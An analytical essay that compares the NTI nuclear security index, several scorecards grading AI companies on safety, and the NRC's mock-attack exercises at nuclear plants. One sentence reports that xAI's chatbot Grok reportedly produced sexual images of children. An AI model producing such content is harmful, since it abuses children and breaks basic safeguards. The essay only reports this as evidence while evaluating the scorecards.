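NTI would like to assess individual sites but considers this impossible at present because details such as wall thickness and lock types are secret. It therefore openly assumes that countries with appropriate laws and regulations are more likely to have sound procedures at their sites.

The assumption that stronger rules mean better security is plausible on average. A country with no rule on vetting guards probably has more unvetted guards than a country with one. The assumption is much less reliable for a single country, which may have excellent laws but enforce them poorly. No one can check it across countries without site data, and the index relies on the assumption because that data is missing.

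NTI reports that the 2023 scores of the 22 countries with material correlated strongly with other measures: 0.89 with the World Bank's rating of regulatory quality, 0.87 with a ranking of how peaceful countries are, and 0.76 with income per head (1 would be a perfect match). Well-governed countries may protect their material better, or the index may largely measure good government in general, including the ability to write and publish regulations. Some of the correlation is built in, because the index itself scores political stability, governance and corruption.

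Rules are also hard to score when a regulator sets a goal and leaves the method to the operator. Some countries, for example, have dropped fixed intervals for drug and alcohol tests and instead train all staff to watch for changes in their colleagues' behaviour, so a researcher looking for a required interval would find none. NTI had Economist Impact decide such cases one by one, which is fairer to those countries but less objective than asking yes-or-no questions.

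According to NTI, France, Slovakia and Belarus do not require joint exercises. That is a fair criticism of their rules, but their guards and police may still train together.

A country's rank may not reflect the danger its nuclear facilities face, as the United Arab Emirates shows. In September 2026, The National's *UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection* (2026) reported the country's place in the sabotage ranking and its higher scores on key measures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide to the same edition used military attacks on the country's Barakah power plant as an example of the growing risks to nuclear facilities. Both can be right because a country may have some of the world's best rules against sabotage and still have a power plant within range of hostile missiles.

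The index is good evidence that a rule is missing, a treaty is unratified or a government has stopped publishing information, but weak evidence that any particular site could stop an attack. It also shows change over time within a country fairly well, because most gaps in public information, such as those caused by a habit of secrecy, affect that country's score in every edition.

### The Indian objections

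The first edition, published in January 2012, ranked India near the bottom of 32 countries. Indian analysts objected to its sources, its use of proxy estimates where public facts were lacking, and its weights.

The complaint about sources is partly about secrecy. A country that keeps its regulations confidential will score lower than one that publishes the same regulations on a website, even if its sites are better protected. NTI accepts this and argues that low scores for secretive countries are appropriate because missing information reduces other countries' confidence. That argument is reasonable if the index measures how much reassurance a country gives its neighbours, but poor if readers take the index to measure how well the material is protected, as most newspaper headlines about it do.

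Proxies are the weakest part of the method. For the 2023 edition, Economist Impact could find no public information on physical protection at sites in Iran, Israel and North Korea, where military or similar forces guard them. It scored the sophistication of those countries' armed forces instead, on a scale from 0 to 4, while other countries could score up to 5. A country scores higher for heavy spending on military research and modern equipment. This gives some indication of the resources available to the guards, but a well-equipped military can still guard a storage site carelessly. The researchers also assumed that military control meant strict discipline in matters such as transport security and emergency response.

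The researchers were less generous about Israel's rules on accounting for nuclear material. NTI acknowledges that Israel more than likely has such regulations, but the researchers scored that indicator conservatively because they saw no proof. Israel's silence therefore lowered its score in one part of the index, while its military reputation raised it in another. There is a reason for each decision, but a country in India's position could fairly ask why these were the right ones.

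India's score depends on a different kind of estimate. Nuclear-armed countries mostly do not declare their military stocks, so the researchers used figures from independent institutes. When a source gave a range, they used the midpoint, so 5 to 10 kilograms became 7.5. They then put the totals into broad bands to keep small errors from affecting scores. This deals with much of the uncertainty, but a small error can still move a country near the edge of a band into the next one.

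The Indian critics had a stronger case against the weights than NTI's openness about them might suggest. The index takes off points for large and growing stocks of nuclear material, and according to NTI, India was one of eight countries that increased their stocks in the three years before the 2023 edition. A government that regards its arsenal as essential cannot earn those points back through better guards, so it may see the index as an argument for disarmament presented as a security assessment. NTI can answer that more material means more to steal, and that anyone may change the weights in the spreadsheet, which the 2012 edition already had tools for. But newspapers report the default ranking, and few readers will open the spreadsheet.

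Sam Nunn, the former US senator who co-founded NTI, tried to head off this kind of resentment at the launch. He told reporters that the index was "not about congratulating some countries and chastising others", according to NTI's statement. NTI hoped that governments would use it to prepare for the Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul that year. But it is hard to rank countries without praising some and criticising others, and a ranking that nobody minded would probably have little effect. The 2026 edition at least weakens any suspicion that NTI, an American organisation, favours the United States.

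### Does the ranking change anything?

Some governments pay attention to the index. Finland has publicly cited its score, and more than half of the governments NTI contacted in 2023 replied. NTI's *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026) lists officials from Senegal, the United Kingdom and Jordan among the speakers at the launch of the latest edition.

But a government can have a good score without having done anything to get it. A rule changed because of a bad score would be better evidence of the index's influence, but the available facts are ambiguous. According to NTI, only Finland and Switzerland have added a requirement for annual joint exercises since 2023. Both have hosted IAEA missions, and Finland was already using the findings of its 2022 mission to rewrite its nuclear law. The index may have helped, but the IAEA's reviewers gave Finland more specific advice.

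India is the clearest case of the ranking failing to produce visible cooperation. It rejected its placing in 2012, and in 2023 it was among the countries that sent no official reply to the data check.

The worldwide record doesn't settle the question either. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in the 2012 edition to 22 in 2018. But leaders were making promises at the Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, and NTI itself credits the summits with the progress of that period. The progress did not continue after the summits ended, although NTI kept publishing the index. The median score of countries with material fell in 2023, and the two largest holders did worse in the 2026 edition. NTI also gives countries credit for hosting an IAEA mission, yet the IAEA carried out slightly fewer missions a year in the decade to 2024 than between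 2005 and 2010, before the index existed. The IAEA's limited capacity may explain some of that decline.

Research on other rankings is more encouraging. The US State Department publishes a yearly report that grades governments on their efforts to stop human trafficking. *Politics by Number* (Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, 2015) found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report included them, and that countries on its "watch list" were also more likely to do so. Kelley and Simmons argue that publishing comparable numbers is a form of social power, because voters, officials and foreign governments can all see which countries are behind.

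This finding supports NTI's approach, with two reservations. First, the State Department represents a powerful government, and American law allows it to withhold some aid from countries with the worst grade, while NTI can only embarrass them. Second, passing a law against trafficking is an input measure. The study shows that public grades can change statutes, but not that fewer people were trafficked as a result. Similarly, NTI might get more countries to adopt cybersecurity rules and still not know whether any network had become harder to break into.

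*The Power of Ranking* (2019), by Kelley, Simmons and Rush Doshi, studied a ranking with no such government behind it, the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which compared how easy each country's rules made it to run a company. The study found that governments changed their regulations in response, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to improve their rank. India, which dismissed NTI's ranking, was the main case study. It ran a campaign across several ministries to improve its place in the World Bank's ranking, and rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

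The difference probably comes from the audience. Indian politicians believed that foreign investors looked at the *Doing Business* ranking, so a higher place could bring money and votes. Few investors choose a country based on its nuclear security. The officials responsible for nuclear security are also the least used to explaining themselves to outsiders, and they can most easily justify refusing.

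Once a ranking becomes important, its data may also be compromised. The World Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business* in 2021, after reviews had found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. NTI's reliance on public documents gives its index some protection, because outsiders can look up the regulation behind a suspicious score. That protection is weaker for the scores on political stability, governance and corruption, which in 2023 came from proprietary ratings by the Economist group's analysts, and for details that governments supplied in private.

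NTI could use its own data to produce better evidence of its influence. In 2026 it increased the credit for rules that require regular testing. If countries adopt such rules faster over the next few years than they did before, and faster than they adopt comparable rules whose credit did not change, the ranking is probably part of the reason.

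## How scorecards grade AI companies

NTI can rank countries without their permission because it works mostly from public laws and commitments. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, grades AI companies in much the same way. The fourth and latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026, gave none of the nine companies better than a C+. In its short summary of the results, the institute says it hopes that making safety practices visible and comparable will put companies under "reputational pressure".

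### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute chose companies mainly by how well their models did on a public leaderboard in April 2026. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why it included the French company Mistral.

Staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it was public, such as model documentation, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. To fill gaps, the institute emailed each company 35 survey questions in April, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

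Seven outside experts in AI and its governance, all volunteers, did the grading. The overall score takes three steps:

1. Each reviewer reads the evidence for a domain and gives every company a letter grade for it.
2. The domain score is the average of these grades.
3. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

Not every reviewer grades every domain, and the institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. One reviewer might base a governance grade mainly on whistleblower protection and another on the company's legal structure. The grading guidance is brief. In governance, for instance, a C means "basic accountability mechanisms" with limited clarity or inconsistent application.

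These are the results, with the overall score in the second column.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
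| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The industry as a whole is weakest in the existential safety domain, which concerns plans for controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy, and graded them higher than the rest mainly for their research and support of outside researchers.

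### Recomputing Anthropic's score

The letters convert to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7 and a C+ is 2.3. For Anthropic's six domains, that gives:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The institute reports an overall score of 2.66 for Anthropic. Converting the company's letter grades back into numbers gives a different score because each letter is counted as the lowest score that earns it. A company with a domain average of 2.6 gets a C+, the same as one with 2.3, so the conversion loses the extra 0.3. Anthropic's letters are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

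The same calculation gives every company too low a score. OpenAI gets 2.10 instead of 2.28, and Mistral gets 0.12 instead of 0.33. A score of 2.66 is a C+ because a B- requires 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, although one passage in the institute's report gives it that grade.

The arithmetic therefore looks sound, but outsiders can only confirm that the total is possible. The institute publishes the six domain averages as letters, not the numbers needed to check the total, and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

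### What the indicators measure

The 37 indicators can be sorted roughly into four kinds.

| Kind | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input measures | 25 | Safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies, watermarking, evaluations before release |
| Tests of models | 4 | Public safety benchmarks, including two from Stanford University |
| Record of harm | 1 | Major safety incidents and the company's response |
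| Statements of position and voluntary participation | 7 | Signing the EU's Code of Practice, leaders' warnings about extreme risks, views on regulation |

Some of the input measures are better evidence than a law on paper. The six in the risk assessment domain cover what companies have done, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But a company earns credit for running and documenting a good test, much as a country earns points from NTI for requiring tests of its security plans.

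All four tests of models are in the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score, so they can count for no more than that. Reviewers were also wary of the tests, and described passing the benchmarks as clearing "basic functionality". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reasonably advises readers to treat the grades as a guide to how a company is run, not as a ranking of its products. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker from the security company Gray Swan, which tests and ranks the models themselves.

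Two of the seven indicators in the last group concern the institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the institute recruited celebrities and politicians to sign the statement.

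Answering the survey and having the chief executive sign the statement are each unlikely to affect a company's score much. If a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, so the difference between an A+ and an F on one of them would be worth about 0.07 points. That could still change a close ranking. Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose chief executive signed the statement, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither.

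The survey indicator is easier to defend than the one for endorsing a ban on superintelligence. A company that answers detailed questions gives the public information about itself, and a refusal makes the rest of its score less reliable. Endorsing a ban is a policy position, and a company could reject it and still have excellent safeguards. The grading sheet also lists how many current employees have signed (six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI), but these counts reveal little about how those companies are run.

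### Stolen weights and unchecked claims

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, such as whether a model could help a hacker. This is a different problem from protecting the weights, since a company might test carefully whether its model could help a hacker and still leave the weights on a poorly protected server.

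The safety frameworks domain partly fills the gap, since some frameworks include promises about security. Google DeepMind got credit for matching its security levels to a scheme from the research organisation RAND. But the index does not assess whether a thief could copy the model. NTI cannot inspect a plutonium store either, but it can at least read the regulations that apply to it.

The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. For example, the grading sheet cites a survey response in which Anthropic said that most of the policies and safeguards in its safety framework were fully in operation. The reviewers could not check this, though METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to check such a statement.

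### Three other scorecards

#### SaferAI

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk, grades only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A company gets nothing for a practice its framework does not mention, and 50 per cent for a decent description with important gaps. Firm commitments, such as "we will", score higher than tentative wording, such as "we may consider".

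Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 and the median was 18. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. All 12 companies scored zero on the criterion of promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Anthropic has since given up its veto over what METR's embedded team publishes.

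Like NTI, SaferAI grades whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for defining danger thresholds that are far too high, or for promising an audit and then hiring a weak auditor. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting evaluation results, even though its framework committed it to sharing them.

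#### AI Lab Watch

One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, produced AI Lab Watch. The July 2025 version (AI Lab Watch, 2025) scored seven companies in seven categories with fixed weights, from 27 per cent for risk assessment to 6 per cent for planning, so anyone can recompute the totals. Anthropic's total score of 27 per cent came mostly from risk assessment and its contribution to safety research.

It also graded security, which the Future of Life Institute considers impossible to do with public information. The category covers whether companies are preparing to protect their weights and code from the most capable hackers, and it makes up 12 per cent of the total. Google DeepMind scored 5 per cent, Anthropic 3 per cent, and the other five companies, including OpenAI, zero. A low score could mean that a company has weak protection or that it says little about its plans, and outsiders cannot tell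 which.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote of his scores, "I don't feel great about the numbers," and described the site mainly as a collection of information. One reader replied that percentages based on guesswork were silly and asked what a score of 37 per cent was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman (2025) announced that he had stopped maintaining the site in September, so it is now a snapshot of mid-2025.

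#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford-led researchers have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It measures how much companies disclose about their models, not how safe the models are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies after contacting 23, with an average of about 41 out of 100. IBM, which the other three scorecards leave out, got 95, the highest score in the index's history. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

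The average had been 58 a year earlier. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, but cautions that the researchers had changed the criteria for the first time, making them harder. IBM's result shows that a very high score was still possible. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes such differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives.

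### Where the scorecards disagree

Anthropic comes first on all three scorecards in this table, but the order below it varies.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| Microsoft | Not rated | 18% | 3% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |
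| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No framework to rate | 1% |

Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI, while the other two ranked OpenAI higher. AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind much more credit for safety research and for planning, where OpenAI scored zero. It had no category for governance, the area where OpenAI does best relative to DeepMind on the other scorecards. SaferAI gave OpenAI 35 per cent for risk governance and DeepMind 11 per cent, partly because OpenAI describes which internal group reviews a model and how its board can reverse a decision.

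SaferAI ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at explicit commitments. Meta's framework had more detail on how a catastrophe might happen and on monitoring models after release, while DeepMind's used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also count safety research, and DeepMind publishes far more of it than Meta.

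The Transparency Index gave DeepSeek 32 points and Meta 31, but the AI Safety Index ranks Meta fourth and DeepSeek eighth. A company can be fairly open about how it built a model and still have no published plan for preventing a catastrophe. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Meta published a fuller safety framework in 2026.

A company's rank depends heavily on what a scorecard counts. Meta, for example, could truthfully advertise that it ranks above Google DeepMind for safety frameworks. This is no reason to dismiss any of the scorecards.

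Agreement between the scorecards is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence. It also uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. The institute's reviewers do their own grading, but if SaferAI overlooked something important, the institute might well have missed it too.

### Objections

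#### The publisher is a campaigner

The institute wants governments to regulate AI strictly, and in February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share its concerns. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes one of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants proof that companies can cut the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, which he says is in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. No AI company is close to being able to prove that, so a reviewer with this standard will give low grades for existential safety.

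In its defence, the institute says it chose expert reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, and that it publishes its evidence and the companies' survey answers. Readers can therefore check the facts behind a grade. But reviewers with no financial conflict can still hold strong opinions, and the panel would be more convincing if one or two members doubted the risk of catastrophe.

The reviewers' views probably affect how low the grades are more than how the companies rank. Leaving out existential safety and recomputing the scores from the letter grades in the other five domains raises Anthropic from 2.55 to 2.80 but keeps the top four companies in the same order. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the impression that the whole industry is failing.

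SaferAI has a smaller conflict of interest. It helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked G42 third of 12. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its scores.

#### Reviewers have too much discretion

Two equally careful panels could grade the same company differently. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagreed about the evidence on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent.

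Its case for discretion is that experts can emphasise what matters most. This is an advantage over NTI's method, under which one yes-or-no question about a regulator outweighs all the rules on guarding a site. A reviewer who reads that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers can treat this as serious without waiting for anyone to revise a formula. But readers cannot see how much it affected the grade. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank, but publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without names, would do reviewers little harm.

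#### Openness earns better grades than safety

The institute admits that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A company that has strong safeguards but publishes little about them will score badly. Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover practices companies ought to describe in public. The score therefore measures accountability more than safety, as with NTI's low scores for secretive countries.

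Disclosure does not always help a company. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and that outsiders finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside the company. Reviewers could hold both facts against it. A company that kept quiet would not have given them such specific grounds for criticism, but it would probably have received a low grade for its silence.

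#### Open models are at a disadvantage

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights. Mistral's customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, and the company argues that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training, and a company has little control over that once anyone can download the weights. But the index mainly criticizes Mistral for having no published safety framework or governance structure. Mistral promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish a framework, and it could have done so while still releasing open models.

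### How the companies responded

Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The five that answered have the highest scores. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it counts as an indicator and gives reviewers evidence for other indicators. Meta and Google DeepMind, for instance, supplied details about whistleblowing that they had not fully published.

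Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had shown almost no interest in it at first. But the number of answers has stopped growing. Five of eight companies also replied for the previous edition, in December 2025. Meta was then the only American company to refuse, according to Kulp, and has since joined in, while xAI has stopped answering for the first time since the index began. (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI.)

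Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The survey may have contributed, but reviewers also had better reasons to change both companies' grades. Meta published a fuller safety framework, and xAI's chatbot, Grok, reportedly produced sexual images of children.

Tegmark also told Kulp that companies had improved over time, citing Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy. A scorecard can plausibly bring about changes like this, which cost companies little money and are easy to see. Pledges to stop developing a dangerous model could cost far more, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

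These four companies hold the top four places. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a B-.

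Several factors could explain why Anthropic's grade rose despite its retreat from the pause pledge. Reviewers still found its framework the most detailed, and the framework now provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The panel also had a new member, and a small change in the average can move a grade across a boundary. The scoring also gives any single promise little weight. If a reviewer treated the pause pledge as part of one of the four safety framework indicators, weighted the four equally and took a full grade point off that indicator for the retreat, Anthropic's overall score would fall by only about 0.04.

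The institute can reply that it criticised the retreat prominently and that its first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse it. Axios led its report with the weakened pledges, so the text of the index did put pressure on the companies. The grades put much less pressure on them. Anthropic's overall score was 2.64 in the summer 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), 2.67 that winter and 2.66 in 2026, so anyone following only the scores would see no sign of the retreat.

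### Compared with the NTI Index

| | NTI Index, 2023 | AI Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed and public; readers can change them | None within a domain; the six domains count equally | Fixed and public | Points add up to a total out of 100 |
| Part played by those assessed | Governments can dispute preliminary scores | Companies can answer a survey before the grading | None; other SaferAI researchers review the scores | Companies can write their own report and clarify their practices |
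| Earlier editions | NTI rescores them with the new questions | Earlier grades stand | Criteria stay fixed | Earlier scores stand, despite new criteria |

NTI's fixed weights make its index easier to check but also easier to game, because a government can look up exactly how many points a new regulation would add. The AI Safety Index relies on reviewers' discretion, which gives some protection against gaming. A company cannot look up how a new policy would change its grade, and a reviewer may notice that a policy is empty even if it would satisfy a checklist. The disadvantage is that a company with a C- cannot work out which improvement would raise its grade to a C, although the reviewers' written recommendations help.

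A little over half of the governments that NTI approached replied to its data check, as did a little over half of the AI companies asked to check theirs. But governments could see their preliminary scores and object, whereas the AI companies answered questions before anyone had graded them. The institute's published method doesn't let companies correct mistakes in their draft grading sheets, and it invites corrections only afterwards. Showing companies the evidence but not the grades would let them correct factual errors without giving them much chance to lobby the reviewers.

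The Stanford researchers involve the companies most. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports on their own models, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers had to prepare the other six reports themselves, including Anthropic's, even though Anthropic has the best grade for information sharing in the AI Safety Index.

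Neither the AI Safety Index nor the Transparency Index recalculates old results when its questions change. The 2026 AI Safety Index added indicators for safety incidents and military use of AI to its current harms domain. A company whose grade fell in that domain might have behaved worse, or the reviewers might have looked at its military contracts for the first time.

Rescoring past editions with new indicators is harder for the institute than for NTI, whose researchers can apply a new yes-or-no question to an old regulation. The institute's volunteers would have to regrade the old evidence already knowing what happened next. Whenever it adds an indicator, the institute could more easily ask them for two grades, one with the new indicator and one without, and compare the second with the previous edition.

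## Testing protection instead of reading the rules

Scorecards and the NTI Index assess companies and countries mostly on what they have written down. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reads documents too, but it also stages mock attacks on nuclear power stations to test whether the guards can stop them. It has run these force-on-force exercises since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). A station could expect one every eight years before the attacks of September 2001 and every three years afterward, an interval Congress made law in 2005.

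The programme also covers two fuel plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, that handle highly enriched uranium. Mock attackers at a power station simulate sabotage, while those at a fuel plant may also simulate stealing the uranium.

### How a staged attack works

In 2025 an inspection took two separate weeks on site. The inspectors spent the first week touring the plant, reading the guards' written strategy and playing out attacks on a mock-up. They then wrote scenarios to test possible weak points, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. Two weeks later, mock attackers tried to reach enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. Both sides used electronic gear in place of live weapons, and a second guard force protected the plant during the exercise.

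The operator knows when the mock attack will come, and its staff see the scenario in advance because they have to plan the safety arrangements. They can object to parts they think are unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.

It matters a good deal who plays the attackers. Operators used to assemble the teams themselves and often included guards from their own sites, according to an archived fact sheet, *force on force*. There are now two standing teams, one managed by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, and the other by the utilities Entergy and NextEra. The NRC and its military advisers supervise both teams to catch conflicts of interest, but the attackers still work for organisations that have an interest in the plants winning.

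### What the public learns

The NRC must report the results of these exercises to Congress each year, most recently in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, sent in June 2026. The NRC scores an exercise by the "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage.

| Outcome | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
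|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their approved strategy and protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers simulated destroying part of the target set | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers simulated destroying all of it | 2 |
| Indeterminate | A fault in the exercise made the result unreliable | 0 |
| Cancelled | Bad weather, or the lapse in government funding | 3 |

Between 2018 and 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year. The older record was much worse. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the NRC, counts 27 failures among the 57 plants tested by 1998. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), he accepts that security has improved significantly since then. The improvement is probably real, because the NRC assumed a larger attacking force after 2001.

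The public doesn't learn which stations failed. All eight failures led to "green" findings, the lowest of the NRC's four grades of significance. The NRC's website shows only whether a security finding is green or worse, so a lost mock battle looks the same as a minor lapse in access control. The grade is therefore a poor guide to what happened in the exercise, though the NRC can defend it on the ground that it promptly reviews any serious weakness and has the operator compensate for it while working on a permanent repair.

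### Estimating the chance of stopping an attack

Nobody can stage enough attacks on one site to measure directly how often its guards would win, so engineers estimate it. The standard formula has two factors:

P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

P(E) is the effectiveness of the whole system. P(I) is the probability that the guards interrupt the attackers, meaning that they reach the attackers before they finish. P(N) is the probability that the guards then defeat, or "neutralise", them. If P(I) is 0.9 and P(N) is 0.8, P(E) is 0.72, so the guards would stop 72 of every 100 such attacks.

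Only alarms that leave the guards enough time to arrive count towards P(I). Suppose an attacker passes two such alarms, which detect him with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The chance that both miss him is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so P(I) is 0.9. A third alarm right beside the target would not raise P(I), because the guards would arrive too late.

P(N) is harder to estimate, and engineers use simulations, expert judgement and the record of past exercises.

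Because the factors multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. At the example site, even guards who won every fight would raise the total only to 0.9. The result applies to only one route and one kind of attacker. An intelligent attacker looks for the easiest way in, so the route with the lowest result determines how well the site is protected.

The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs, and an exercise can show that they are wrong. The guards may take longer than the plan assumes, or one team may not hear another's radio call. NRC staff write that after more than twenty years, exercises still reveal weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans".

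### Why a few tests prove little

A clean record over a small number of exercises leaves room for a high failure rate. Suppose that guards have won 20 exercises out of 20, and that their true chance of losing any one of them is p. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Guards who lose 14 per cent of the time would still win 20 in a row about one time in twenty. A record of 20 straight wins therefore rules out only failure rates above 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

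| Exercises, all won | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A station that holds two exercises every three years would need about 90 years to complete 59, and by then it would have replaced its guards several times. Two wins in one inspection are therefore weak statistical evidence about that station. The inspectors can learn more from watching how the guards won, including whether it was close.

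The industry-wide figures are more reliable. Two failures in 33 exercises is a rate of 6 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 20 per cent. Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of plants fail each year. That fits most years since 2018, although the NRC recorded no failures in 2020 or 2024.

### The changes of 2026

American stations will now face fewer of these tests. In January 2026 the NRC cut its own exercises from two per inspection to one and added a closer look at one of the exercises that operators run themselves every year. Its staff soon asked to go back to two, arguing in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that a single exercise might end quickly or test only one line of attack.

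The commissioners refused and kept the single exercise, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of 2 April. They also decided that once the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC is to stop running exercises at power stations and only observe one that the operator conducts. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked for this change. Lyman points out that the NRC's own staff had not offered it as an option.

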